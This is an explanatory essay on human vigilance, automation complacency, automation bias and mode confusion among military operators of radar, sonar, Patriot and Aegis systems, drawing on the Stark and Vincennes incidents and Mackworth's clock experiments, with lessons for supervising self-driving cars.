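# How Militaries Have Designed for Inattentive Operators, and What Carries Over to Self-Driving Vehicles

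## Why people stop watching machines that usually work

People who supervise a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying close attention to it. They are needed only when the machine gets something wrong, which may happen after hours or months with nothing to do. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, first in radar operators and later in pilots, plant controllers, missile crews and drivers.

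During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the highly automated Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The next year, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, emailed Army researchers to ask, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley (2017), the engineering psychologist who led the research that followed, quotes the email in *Patriot Wars*. The research was called the Patriot Vigilance project, after Vane's word, although boredom turned out to be only part of the problem.

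### Supervisory control

The Patriot crews were doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person sets goals, monitors the machine and intervenes when needed. The idea grew out of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on spacecraft. Radio signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it from moment to moment, and some of the control has to happen on board. With cruise control, for example, the driver picks a speed, watches the traffic and brakes when the car ahead slows down. A Patriot operator does the same kind of work with far more at stake, watching a display of aircraft and missiles that the computer has already classified.

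*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for Army commanders and designers, lists the jobs that Sheridan thought would remain with the person: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. During a quiet shift, the operator has only the monitoring to do.

Sheridan also drew up a ten-step scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. Two neighbouring steps in the middle correspond to terms used throughout the subject. A machine with a person in the loop acts only if that person approves, while a machine with a person on the loop acts unless that person stops it. A navigation app that offers a quicker route and waits for a tap keeps the driver in the loop; an app that switches to the new route unless the driver declines puts the driver on the loop. Patriot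 has both kinds of mode. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

A missile system with an operator on the loop, rather than in it, can still fire if that operator dozes off. Describing someone as on the loop therefore specifies their authority but gives little indication of whether they are paying attention. US rules have long required "positive human control" of air defence systems, and Hawley complains that officials consider the rule satisfied by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

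Official American usage differs slightly from the definitions above. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) counts certain fire-and-forget missiles as "human in the loop" weapons because a person chose the target, although nobody approves anything after launch. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. That wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive containing it be updated within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

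### Four failures that people run together

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Vane complained to the researchers of Patriot operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation". These are different problems. An operator can watch the screen for a whole shift and still believe everything on it, and a longer break won't make that operator more skeptical. Much of the writing on the subject conflates the two problems, so it helps to treat them separately.

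The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they keep watch. It happens even when operators are looking in the right place and trying to do the job. Drawing on laboratory studies, Hawley and colleagues estimate that even highly motivated people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Because the decrement grows with time on watch, shorter watches and breaks could reduce it. Signals that are brighter, last longer or come more often could also help.

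Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than its real reliability warrants, usually after a long run without failures. The operator stops looking, or looks only now and then, because looking has turned up nothing for weeks. Rest does not cure it, since a driver can be complacent in the first minute of a trip. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried out the company's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reproduces an email in which he wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits." He had been busy with messages and calls, and he added that he knew this was not a recommended use. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that knowing the rule does not protect a driver much. A remedy would have to change what the operator expects,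 for instance through practice with a machine that fails, or check that the operator is watching.

The word "warrants" is hard to apply because it is sensible to check a reliable machine less often. A person who checks a machine that fails once a year as often as one that fails every hour is wasting effort. To call somebody complacent, an investigator needs a standard for how often that person should have looked, and after an accident it is easy to set that standard too high.

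Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, and it can happen even when people aren't bored. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. Users of the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. Independent evidence shown beside the machine's answer could help, as could training in how to question that answer and rules that give people the time and authority to reject it.

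Writers use the terms "automation bias" and "complacency" differently. Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. An error of omission can look exactly like complacency from the outside. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the operator saw contrary evidence and discounted it, or never looked.

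The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person intervenes slowly or poorly because they lost track of the situation, or lost skill, while a machine was in control. An operator who is alert and suitably wary of the machine may respond to an alarm at once but still have to work out what has been going on. Hawley reads Vane's "one minute of panic" as a description of this rush to catch up. Skill is lost more slowly, and Hawley points to pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight control and find their manual flying getting worse. An extra alarm addresses neither problem. A display that makes the situation easy to follow might help the operator catch up faster, doing a real share of the task would keep them informed, and regular hands-on practice could preserve their skill.

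### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is believing that a system is in one operating state when it is in another. A driver who thinks the steering assistance is on, when it has switched itself off, will let the car drift out of its lane. The driver may have been watching the road the whole time, although a witness would probably blame inattention. This is a failure of knowledge, so greater alertness will not correct it unless the display shows the true state.

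Design rules have recognised this for a long time. The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance requires an automated system to alert its user when it has failed or degraded, and when the user has selected a potentially unsafe mode. Ding (2024) goes further and argues that software decisions made years earlier by procurement officials and contractors were an underlying cause of several military accidents for which operators took much of the blame. He does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. But his argument matters when choosing a remedy, because an inquiry that mistakes the effects of a confusing interface for inattention will recommend that crews concentrate harder.

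### Why greater reliability can worsen the monitoring

Suppose an operator reviews fifty of a machine's decisions a day, and one in a hundred is wrong. The operator encounters an error about every two days. If engineers improve the machine until only one decision in ten thousand is wrong, the operator will encounter an error about every 200 days, and will almost certainly become worse at catching errors.

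Part of the reason is perceptual. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, reports that people detect signals less accurately and more slowly as the signals become rarer. In several experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, whether the signals in the later test were frequent or rare. Operators of very reliable machines practice with rare signals every working day.

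The operator's expectations shift as well. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, separates how well a person can tell a signal from noise (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one (the criterion). The National Academies review finds that performance on watch often falls because the criterion rises, while sensitivity holds up. People may simply be learning how rare the signals are. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report an error only when the evidence favours "error" over "no error" by more than

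(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, that threshold is 99 to 1 for the old machine and 9,999 to 1 for the improved one. A reading just strong enough to justify intervening with the old machine is therefore about a hundred times too weak with the improved one. When a miss could kill somebody, the operator should accept weaker evidence in proportion to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but months of uneventful watching make operators inclined to demand stronger evidence.

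Finally, there is less reason to look at all. Each check costs the same effort as before and finds a hundredth as much.

An improved machine can be safer than the older one even if its operator stops catching errors. Suppose the older machine made one wrong decision in a hundred and the operator caught 90 percent of them, leaving one in a thousand uncorrected. If the improved machine makes one wrong decision in ten thousand and the operator catches none, the result is still ten times better. But a designer who assumes that the operator still catches 90 percent will promise one uncorrected error in a hundred thousand decisions, which understates the true rate by a factor of ten. This arithmetic also treats all errors as alike, when those that remain after years of improvement are likely to be strange ones that nobody foresaw and that the operator has no practice in handling.

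### The levels of car automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter for a comparison with military operators:

- Level 2, driver assistance: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked.
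- Level 4: the car drives itself under set conditions and does not need anyone to take over. Robotaxis belong at this level.

A Level 2 driver is on the loop, often with a second or two to act, and remains the driver, in SAE's words, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The obvious risk is complacency. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to lose track of the situation but must take over quickly when asked, so the out-of-the-loop problem is part of normal use. Hawley expects such handovers to go badly, though he bases this on missile crews and airline pilots and offers no trials with cars. At Level 4 the passenger can sleep, but robotaxi companies still employ people to help the vehicles remotely, and Vane's question applies to them too.

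### Four kinds of remedy

Militaries have tried to deal with inattentive operators by changing the schedule, the task or its display, and the training, and by removing the need for attention.

Shorter watches and more frequent rotation are the simplest measure. They need more people but no new equipment, and they directly address the vigilance decrement. They don't reduce complacency, because a rested operator has the same expectations of the machine as the tired one being replaced. Each shift change also brings in someone who hasn't had time to understand the current situation.

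Designers can change the task to give the operator something worth doing, such as looking for artificial targets on a radar screen, or change the display to make something easier to see, such as the system's mode. They often ask operators to keep a log so that they stay alert, but Hawley and colleagues observe that people can write the entries without thinking about what they mean. The same primer reports a more demanding proposal, which is hard for a programme office to accept when it has just paid for automation. Automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens propose that designers weigh the need for active human participation when they decide what to automate, even if the system then performs somewhat below what full automation could achieve in theory.

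Training can reduce complacency and automation bias if trainees encounter cases in which the machine is wrong. It can also maintain manual skill. It works least well for extreme situations, which require a skilled person and are the hardest for instructors to reproduce in a simulator. In Hawley's experience, automation often raises training costs, rather than cutting them as organisations tend to expect, because operators have to understand the machine to know when to overrule it.

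The last option is to let the machine act without the operator, so that a lapse of attention no longer matters. Hawley accepts this for an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, when people could not approve every shot fast enough. This works as far as the machine is reliable, but few systems are reliable enough to handle everything. The tasks left to the operator tend to be those the designers found too difficult or too expensive to automate. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the machine still needs help now and then but the person has become poorly placed to give it.

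## Radar and sonar watches: shorter shifts and artificial signals

In March 1943 RAF Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines from the air, began finding them with a new radar called ASV Mark III. The Signals Museum counts 13 sightings with the radar that month and 24 in April, across all the aircraft that carried it, so an operator could fly patrol after patrol without seeing a submarine. Analyses of real operations suggested that operators started to miss blips after about half an hour on watch, according to *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam, 2007), a review for Canada's defence research agency.

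Coastal Command wanted to know how long a radar watch should last, and in 1943 the Cambridge psychologists Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth sent it an unpublished report with preliminary notes on the best length for an ASV Mark III watch. According to the Medical Research Council's *Progress Report* (1946), the Council made Craik the first director of a new applied psychology unit early in 1944. He died in an accident a year later. Mackworth studied watchkeeping in the laboratory, and his experiments founded the modern study of vigilance.

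In its Tactical Instruction No. 41, RAF Coastal Command told crews that an operator should, when possible, watch the radar screen for no more than 45 minutes and then spend at least an hour on some other duty. It gave eye fatigue as the reason. It is unclear whether the rule came from Craik and Mackworth's report or was already in force when they wrote it. Counts of submarine sightings can't show whether the rule worked, because the radar and the U-boats' tactics were both changing during 1943.

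### The clock test

Mackworth needed a task that resembled a radar watch but that he could score exactly. His participants watched a six-inch black pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. These double jumps occurred twelve times each half hour, or about once in 150 movements, at irregular gaps of 45 seconds to ten minutes. The session lasted two hours.

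People missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used roughly similar signal rates. Detections fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent in one laboratory, and from around 70 percent to a little over 50 percent in the other two.

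Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies for the US Navy. For signals that stay still, such as a spot of light, he found that the loss in performance was small and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. Cutting a watch from four hours to two would therefore leave most of that loss in place. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also criticized researchers for usually averaging their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the part of the watch when performance changes fastest.

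Mackworth tried several ways of preventing the decline. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a group that worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and worked for another half hour. The break restored their performance completely. Arrabito and colleagues add that Mackworth recommended taking the break within the first 30 minutes, before most of the decline occurs.

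Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Listening for the phone made them perform worse overall, but when a caller urged them to try harder, an hour into the session, they improved sharply. A different group could also see a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters had told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this had no effect. The contrast suggests the interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, though a single phone call is weak evidence.

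Telling people how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline. So did amphetamine, at least for a short time. Mackworth and his colleague Russell Davis tested benzedrine and similar drugs for all three British armed services, and the Medical Research Council reports that the services accepted practical rules for giving them. But a drug can't be a permanent part of a watch schedule. Feedback is hard to give on a real patrol because nobody knows which submarines the operator has missed, whereas Mackworth knew when his pointer had jumped.

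### Poor eyesight or high standards?

An operator who reports fewer blips late in a watch may have become worse at distinguishing them from noise, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. To tell which, researchers have to count false alarms as well as detections and analyze the two together using signal detection theory.

The theory assumes that each look at the screen gives the operator some amount of evidence for a target. When there is no target, that amount varies randomly around an average, in a bell-shaped curve. When there is a target, the whole curve shifts upward. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is the operator's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Researchers estimate it as

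d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Here "hits" means the share of targets that the operator reports, and "false alarms" means the share of target-free observations on which the operator reports a target. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An operator with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms has z values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. An operator with 50 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms has z values of about 0 and −2, so d′ is again about 2. The second operator sees targets just as well but has a stricter criterion for reporting them.

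As the previous section explained, the best criterion becomes stricter as targets become rarer. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes the vicious circle hypothesis, which holds that this strictness can reinforce itself. Operators judge how common targets are partly from how often they report one. A strict criterion makes them miss weak targets, so targets seem even rarer and the operators become stricter still. New operators may be especially prone to this because they see many targets in a short time during training, then almost none on a real watch.

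Gawron reports that training with rarer signals reduced the decline in newly trained operators' performance during a watch. This seems to conflict with the National Academies' finding that people who trained with frequent signals later did better. Both could be true, because operators who expect few targets may start the watch with a lower detection rate, which leaves less room for decline, and still find fewer targets overall.

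Psychologists have disagreed about how much of the decline is a change of criterion. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that the criterion became stricter during a watch while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and a colleague had observers watch for brief pauses in a clock hand and reported that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, across many kinds of task.

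*The vigilance decrement* casts some doubt on that result. People make so few false alarms in most of these experiments that estimates of d′ are unreliable. Observers may also stop looking for a while. Suppose the operator with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms looks away for a fifth of the watch. Hits fall to 67 percent and false alarms to 13 percent, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 instead of 2. The operator would seem to have become less sensitive and more cautious, although they had only looked away. Teichner left signal detection measures out of his analysis altogether, partly because false alarms were so rare.

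The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. A break might restore a tired operator's sensitivity, but an operator who has correctly learned that targets are rare would have no reason to expect more of them afterward. Signal injection, which inserts artificial targets into a real display, could change that expectation.

### What artificial targets do to the criterion

To see how large the effect could be, consider an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The threshold from the previous section is then simply (1 − p)/p, where p is now the share of observations that contain a target. With two normal curves of equal width, an observation passes that threshold when its evidence exceeds

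ln((1 − p)/p) / d′ + d′/2,

measured in standard deviations above the average for an empty screen.

When one observation in 1,000 contains a target, the odds against a target are 999 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 999 is 6.91. Halving that and adding 1 gives a criterion of 4.45. Because the average target produces evidence of only 2, fewer than one target in a hundred will look strong enough for the observer to report it.

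Now suppose the system injects enough realistic targets that one observation in 50 contains a target. The odds against a target drop to 49 to 1, and the criterion drops to 2.95. The table shows the result for 100,000 observations of the original display, 100 of which contain real targets.

| | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Observations containing a target | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
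| Criterion | 4.45 | 2.95 |
| Targets detected | 0.7% | 17% |
| False alarms on empty observations | 4 per million | 1.6 per thousand |
| Real targets found, out of 100 | about 1 | 17 |
| Total false alarms | fewer than 1 | about 160 |

With injected signals, the observer finds about 16 more real targets but raises roughly ten more false alarms for each. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, injection would do harm, because it leads the observer to act as though real targets were more common than they are. It helps only if missing a target is at least about ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the target is a submarine closing on a convoy, but harder if every false alarm sends a ship to action stations.

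An officer might get a similar effect by telling operators that misses matter more. In a simulated sonar task that Arrabito and colleagues describe, W. P. Colquhoun told participants in some sessions to report a target only when they were certain, and in others to report anything that sounded like one. They detected substantially more targets when he asked for doubtful ones too. This requires no new equipment, although after weeks of false alarms operators may gradually return to reporting only the targets they are more sure of.

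The calculation models only the criterion. Its ideal observer doesn't get tired, lose interest or look away, and real people follow the rule less strictly. In *Effect of Signal Incidence on Detectability*, a study for the US Navy by the contractor TRACOR, observers looked at filmed output from a digital sonar. Their detections fell linearly as targets became rarer, but they still found some as the target rate approached zero, when the ideal observer would have found practically none. Injection may therefore help a human operator less than the table suggests, because people already detect more of the rare targets without it.

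Designers also need to consider what share of the events on a display are targets. In another of Colquhoun's experiments, people detected more when that share was larger. Increasing the number of targets by a similar amount, without changing their share, made no significant difference. An occasional artificial target would therefore probably do little to improve detection on a display crowded with other echoes.

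### Injection in the sonar room

Sonar operators needed such help more than most. Arrabito and colleagues give typical watches of two to three hours in helicopters, four to eight hours in fixed-wing aircraft, and eight to twelve hours in ships and submarines, with rest when operations allow. Days or weeks can pass without a target, and the operator often doesn't know in advance what the target will sound like. Sonar also requires the kind of comparison from memory that Parasuraman linked to a loss of sensitivity. More than sixty years after Mackworth's experiments, these watches were still at least four times as long as his half hour.

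In 1994 Robert Mackie, Dennis Wylie and Malcolm Smith published four experiments on signal injection and feedback for sonar operators. Participants searched a visual display for passive sonar targets (the noise made by other vessels), while the experimenters added artificial signals that closely resembled those targets. According to Arrabito and colleagues, injection helped participants detect more targets and detect them sooner. However, their summary does not separate real targets from injected ones, and a navy gains nothing if operators only get quicker at finding the artificial signals.

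The reason injection worked is also uncertain. The ideal observer detects more signals because its criterion falls, which also raises false alarms. Arrabito and colleagues instead list injection among the methods that increase sensitivity. Sensitivity might increase because occasional sample signals keep the image of the target fresh in the operator's memory, a possibility Gawron mentions. If so, an operator could find more targets without raising more false alarms. Trials that report both detections and false alarms could help distinguish the two explanations.

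Injection also makes feedback possible on a real watch. Because the position of each artificial target is known, the computer can immediately show the operator a hit or a miss, and supervisors can score the watch. But the computer can't check the operator's other reports this way. In an experiment by Earl Wiener, people who received only partial feedback gave more false alarms than those who received full feedback or none. Feedback confined to injected targets might have the same drawback.

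Gawron's objection is more basic. She compares false signals to crying wolf because they can mislead the operator about what is going on, and she cites evidence that irrelevant signals greatly delay the detection of real ones. Both problems would be worst during an actual attack, when an operator might need several seconds to learn that a contact is artificial. A system could stop injecting false signals when a real contact appears, but only after somebody has noticed it.

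There is little sign that these results changed naval practice. In 2007 Arrabito and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied injection and the other countermeasures in controlled laboratory experiments, but that nobody had yet determined whether they applied to operations. It is not publicly known whether any navy has since made injection a routine part of operational watches, as opposed to training. Airport security agencies use the same idea, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

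Recent work on feedback gives designers only modest guidance. In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) examined whether feedback helps because it informs people or because it motivates them. Their participants watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes, one every two seconds, and pressed a key when the two digits were equal or differed by one. Some received exact feedback, with the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" and their response time. Others saw a happy face after a hit and an angry one after a mistake. Other groups saw a neutral face or the word "Saved" after responding, and one group received no feedback.

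Of the 119 people in the analysis, only those given exact feedback responded faster than the group given none, and they were no more accurate. Diaz and Hancock conclude that the information in feedback matters more than the motivation, but the experiment provides little evidence about preventing a decline because there wasn't one. Across the groups, hits rose and false alarms fell as the session went on, perhaps because the task was too easy. Diaz and Hancock also cite their own systematic review, in which feedback about speed tended to make people faster but less accurate, and feedback about accuracy had the reverse effect. A sonar designer would have to decide whether the operator needs speed or accuracy more.

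### Does the decline happen on real watches?

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, often from students doing a dull task for an hour or two with nothing at stake. A sonar operator has years of training, a crew nearby and a good reason to care. In 1972 Teichner thought that researchers had assumed the decline more than they had shown it. He noted that they usually gave participants very little practice, and he suspected that motivation fell from one session to the next.

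The psychologist Peter Hancock went further. In 2013 he argued that designers and experimenters may largely create the vigilance decrement themselves. He argued that they build dull displays, require people to watch them without a break, and then treat the result as a flaw in human attention. On this view, there is no fixed human limit to plan shifts around, so the remedy is to redesign the task.

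Joel Warm and his colleagues instead attribute the decline to hard work that uses up a person's mental resources. In one of their studies, participants' ratings of mental demand rose steadily during the watch. In 1996, Hancock had himself joined Warm and William Dember in calling the idea that watchkeepers have too little to do "a myth", and they described vigilance tasks as "exacting, capacity-draining assignments". The two explanations are compatible. A display can be tedious and still demand constant effort, because the watcher can never safely ignore it. But Hancock's explanation makes changing the display the priority, while Warm's favours rest or an easier task.

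The best test from a working military operation comes from North Bay, Ontario, where staff of NORAD, the North American air defence command, identify every aircraft that enters Canadian airspace. They must first notice each aircraft on a console that shows radar and transponder data. Pigeau and colleagues (1995), in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, measured how long this took. They found that a vigilance decrement could occur, but it was weaker than in laboratory studies. The midnight shift was especially vulnerable, and detection times also depended on which region the operator was covering.

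This result suggests that the decline also occurs outside laboratories, but it is also a reason not to apply Mackworth's figures directly to an operations room. The problem was concentrated at night, so ordinary sleepiness may account for part of it, and changing the display would do little about that. Moreover, the study measured delays in detection, which are less serious than misses if the aircraft is still hours from anything important.

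Lancaster University's *Improving Sighting Efficiency* describes wartime operational research which found that Coastal Command aircrews' performance at spotting targets stayed steady throughout a ten-hour flight. Some officials took this apparent lack of decline as good news. But performance can be steady and still mediocre, and if most of the decline happens in the first half hour, as Teichner found, figures spread over ten hours could easily miss it. Looking out of a window is also a different job from watching a radar screen.

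Much modern watchkeeping also differs from the laboratory tasks. *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes work such as air traffic control as more than responding to rare events, because operators often have to make complex distinctions and then interpret what they find. The laboratory results therefore have to be tested on each job, whether a drone crew's or a driver's, to see how far they apply.

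OGHFA's *Attention and Vigilance*, part of a human factors guide for aircraft operators, reports that air traffic controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 minutes of rest than when they alternated 60 minutes of each. The difference was larger when alertness was low, as it is at night. Both patterns provide the same total rest and need the same number of staff, but the shorter one requires three times as many handovers.

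## Warship air defence: USS Stark, USS Vincennes and the Navy's redesign

On the evening of 17 May 1987, in the central Persian Gulf, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had an Iraqi Mirage fighter on radar for about eleven minutes before its first missile struck. The signal was clear, unlike the faint ones that radar and sonar operators in Mackworth's time worried about missing. The crew never fired at the aircraft or at the two Exocet missiles it launched, and 37 sailors died. Less than fourteen months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after take-off, with about 290 people on board.

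Both crews worked in a combat information centre, the room where sailors track other vessels and aircraft and control the ship's weapons. A tactical action officer runs the room on the captain's behalf.

### Who was watching on the Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation into the attack. The version of his report that the US Navy (2018) released in response to a freedom of information request omits his opinions and many of his findings but gives a detailed timeline.

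Staff of the Middle East Force had warned the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The captain, Glenn Brindel, attended another briefing on Iraqi flights the day before. At about 20:15 he visited the combat information centre and told the tactical action officer to watch this aircraft closely, which a US radar plane was already tracking.

At 20:50 the technician who operated the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for shooting down missiles, left for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer, and he had not returned when the missiles hit. Brindel went to his cabin at about 20:58, just as the ship's own radar picked up the Mirage, and nobody told him about the contact. At 21:03 an operator asked to send the pilot a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". The ship's second-in-command came in a minute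 later to discuss administrative matters. He saw that the officer was busy, so he waited and did not ask about the aircraft.

At about 21:05 the Mirage turned toward the ship, 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody in the room noticed for roughly two minutes, by which time the pilot was launching his first missile. The tactical action officer then sent for the captain, who was neither in his cabin nor on the bridge, and ordered an ensign to the weapons control console, where the ensign had to ask the second-in-command to get out of the chair. A lookout saw the missile coming and reported it, but a sailor on the telephone circuit didn't pass the warning on to the tactical action officer.

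Sharp's team also established the state of the ship's defences:

| Equipment | State during the attack |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | In stand-by throughout |
| Main fire-control radar | Searching; locked on to the aircraft only in the last minute |
| Second fire-control radar | In stand-by throughout |
| Launchers for chaff, which decoys missiles | Unarmed until the last minute |
| Weapons control console | Empty until the first missile was in the air |
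| Automatic radar tracking | Out of order |

Even the level of readiness was in dispute. Brindel thought he had set a higher one than his officers believed was in force.

The operators found the aircraft and tracked it continuously, so this was not a vigilance decrement of the kind Mackworth measured. They expected the aircraft to fly past and were already collecting data for the routine report they would have to file afterwards. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* explains why that seemed reasonable. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and passed American warships daily. They had hit 40 ships, none of them American. A fresh watch would probably have had the same expectation.

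The Stark case resembles automation complacency, except that the crew mostly trusted the behaviour of Iraqi pilots. There was some trust in machines too. The Naval Institute suggests that crews new to the Gulf learned to assume that the radar planes were monitoring the airspace.

### The alarm that the operator switched off

Stark had a system that could have made the crew question their expectation. The GAO, Congress's auditor, calls the SLQ-32 the Navy's primary electronic warfare system for protecting ships against missiles. It picks up radar signals from aircraft and incoming missiles, and it could sound an alarm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had silenced the alarm. He said afterwards that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals.

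To him it was a nuisance alarm, one that the operator considers unnecessary. Silencing it let him do the rest of his job better, but it meant he had to be looking at the right part of the screen when a missile came. Neither he nor the second operator saw a missile warning there. The Naval Institute's account does not name the investigation that recorded the operator's explanation, and the public version of Sharp's findings is too heavily cut to confirm it.

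Leaving the audible alarm on might not have saved the ship. The system recognised missiles by comparing their signals with a stored library, and its Exocet entry may have been faulty or out of date. The operator did hear the Mirage's radar lock on to the ship, so the crew had at least one warning. An order never to silence the alarm would also have brought back the distraction that made the operator silence it. It would have been more useful to cut the false warnings, or to reserve a distinct sound for missiles and show the tactical action officer when somebody had turned it off.

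There was similar confusion about the Phalanx. In the days after the attack, unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that the gun should have sounded alarms even in manual mode (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). Sharp found that it was in stand-by, not manual, so the missing alarm does not necessarily mean the gun was broken. The gun did have a wiring fault that made it fail one test intermittently, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March.

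Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship without taking the first hit if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. For a rough comparison, an Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz three days before the attack on Stark. Coontz's crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship, so the episode cannot show that Coontz would have stopped an Exocet. But without any new equipment, its crew took the precautions that Stark's crew left until too late.

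### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Its computers recorded what the radar tracked and most operators' button presses. This allowed Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, to compare the recordings with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

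On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, and headed toward the battle. Iran's air force also used the airport. Aegis detected the airliner almost at once. The table compares what the system recorded with the crew's account.

| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew reported or later recalled |
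|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Unknown aircraft, assumed to be an enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | "Possible F-14", an Iranian fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Report to the regional commander of an F-14; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | One operator recalls announcing that it was descending |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The air-warfare officer hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
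| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Several operators recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The airliner climbed without interruption until the first missile struck it at 13,500 feet.

The first error came from the equipment that identifies aircraft. It sends out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The identification supervisor also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty traced this to the way the supervisor's console worked. When the supervisor selected the airliner on his screen, the console picked up replies from the airliner's position at that moment, near Bandar Abbas. The airliner's symbol moved as it flew on, but the supervisor had to move the reception point by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. A military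 aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

This is close to mode confusion, because the supervisor thought he was querying one aircraft while his equipment was set to receive replies from an area the aircraft had already left.

The mistaken altitude is harder to explain. The combat information centre had four large screens, each 42 inches square, which the captain and his senior officers used as their main picture. They showed a track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show live altitude. An operator had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller console display, and remember earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. By 06:50 somebody had labelled the airliner "F-14" on a large screen. The officers could therefore see the crew's mistaken identification at a glance, but had to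 look at another display for the altitude that might have made them doubt it.

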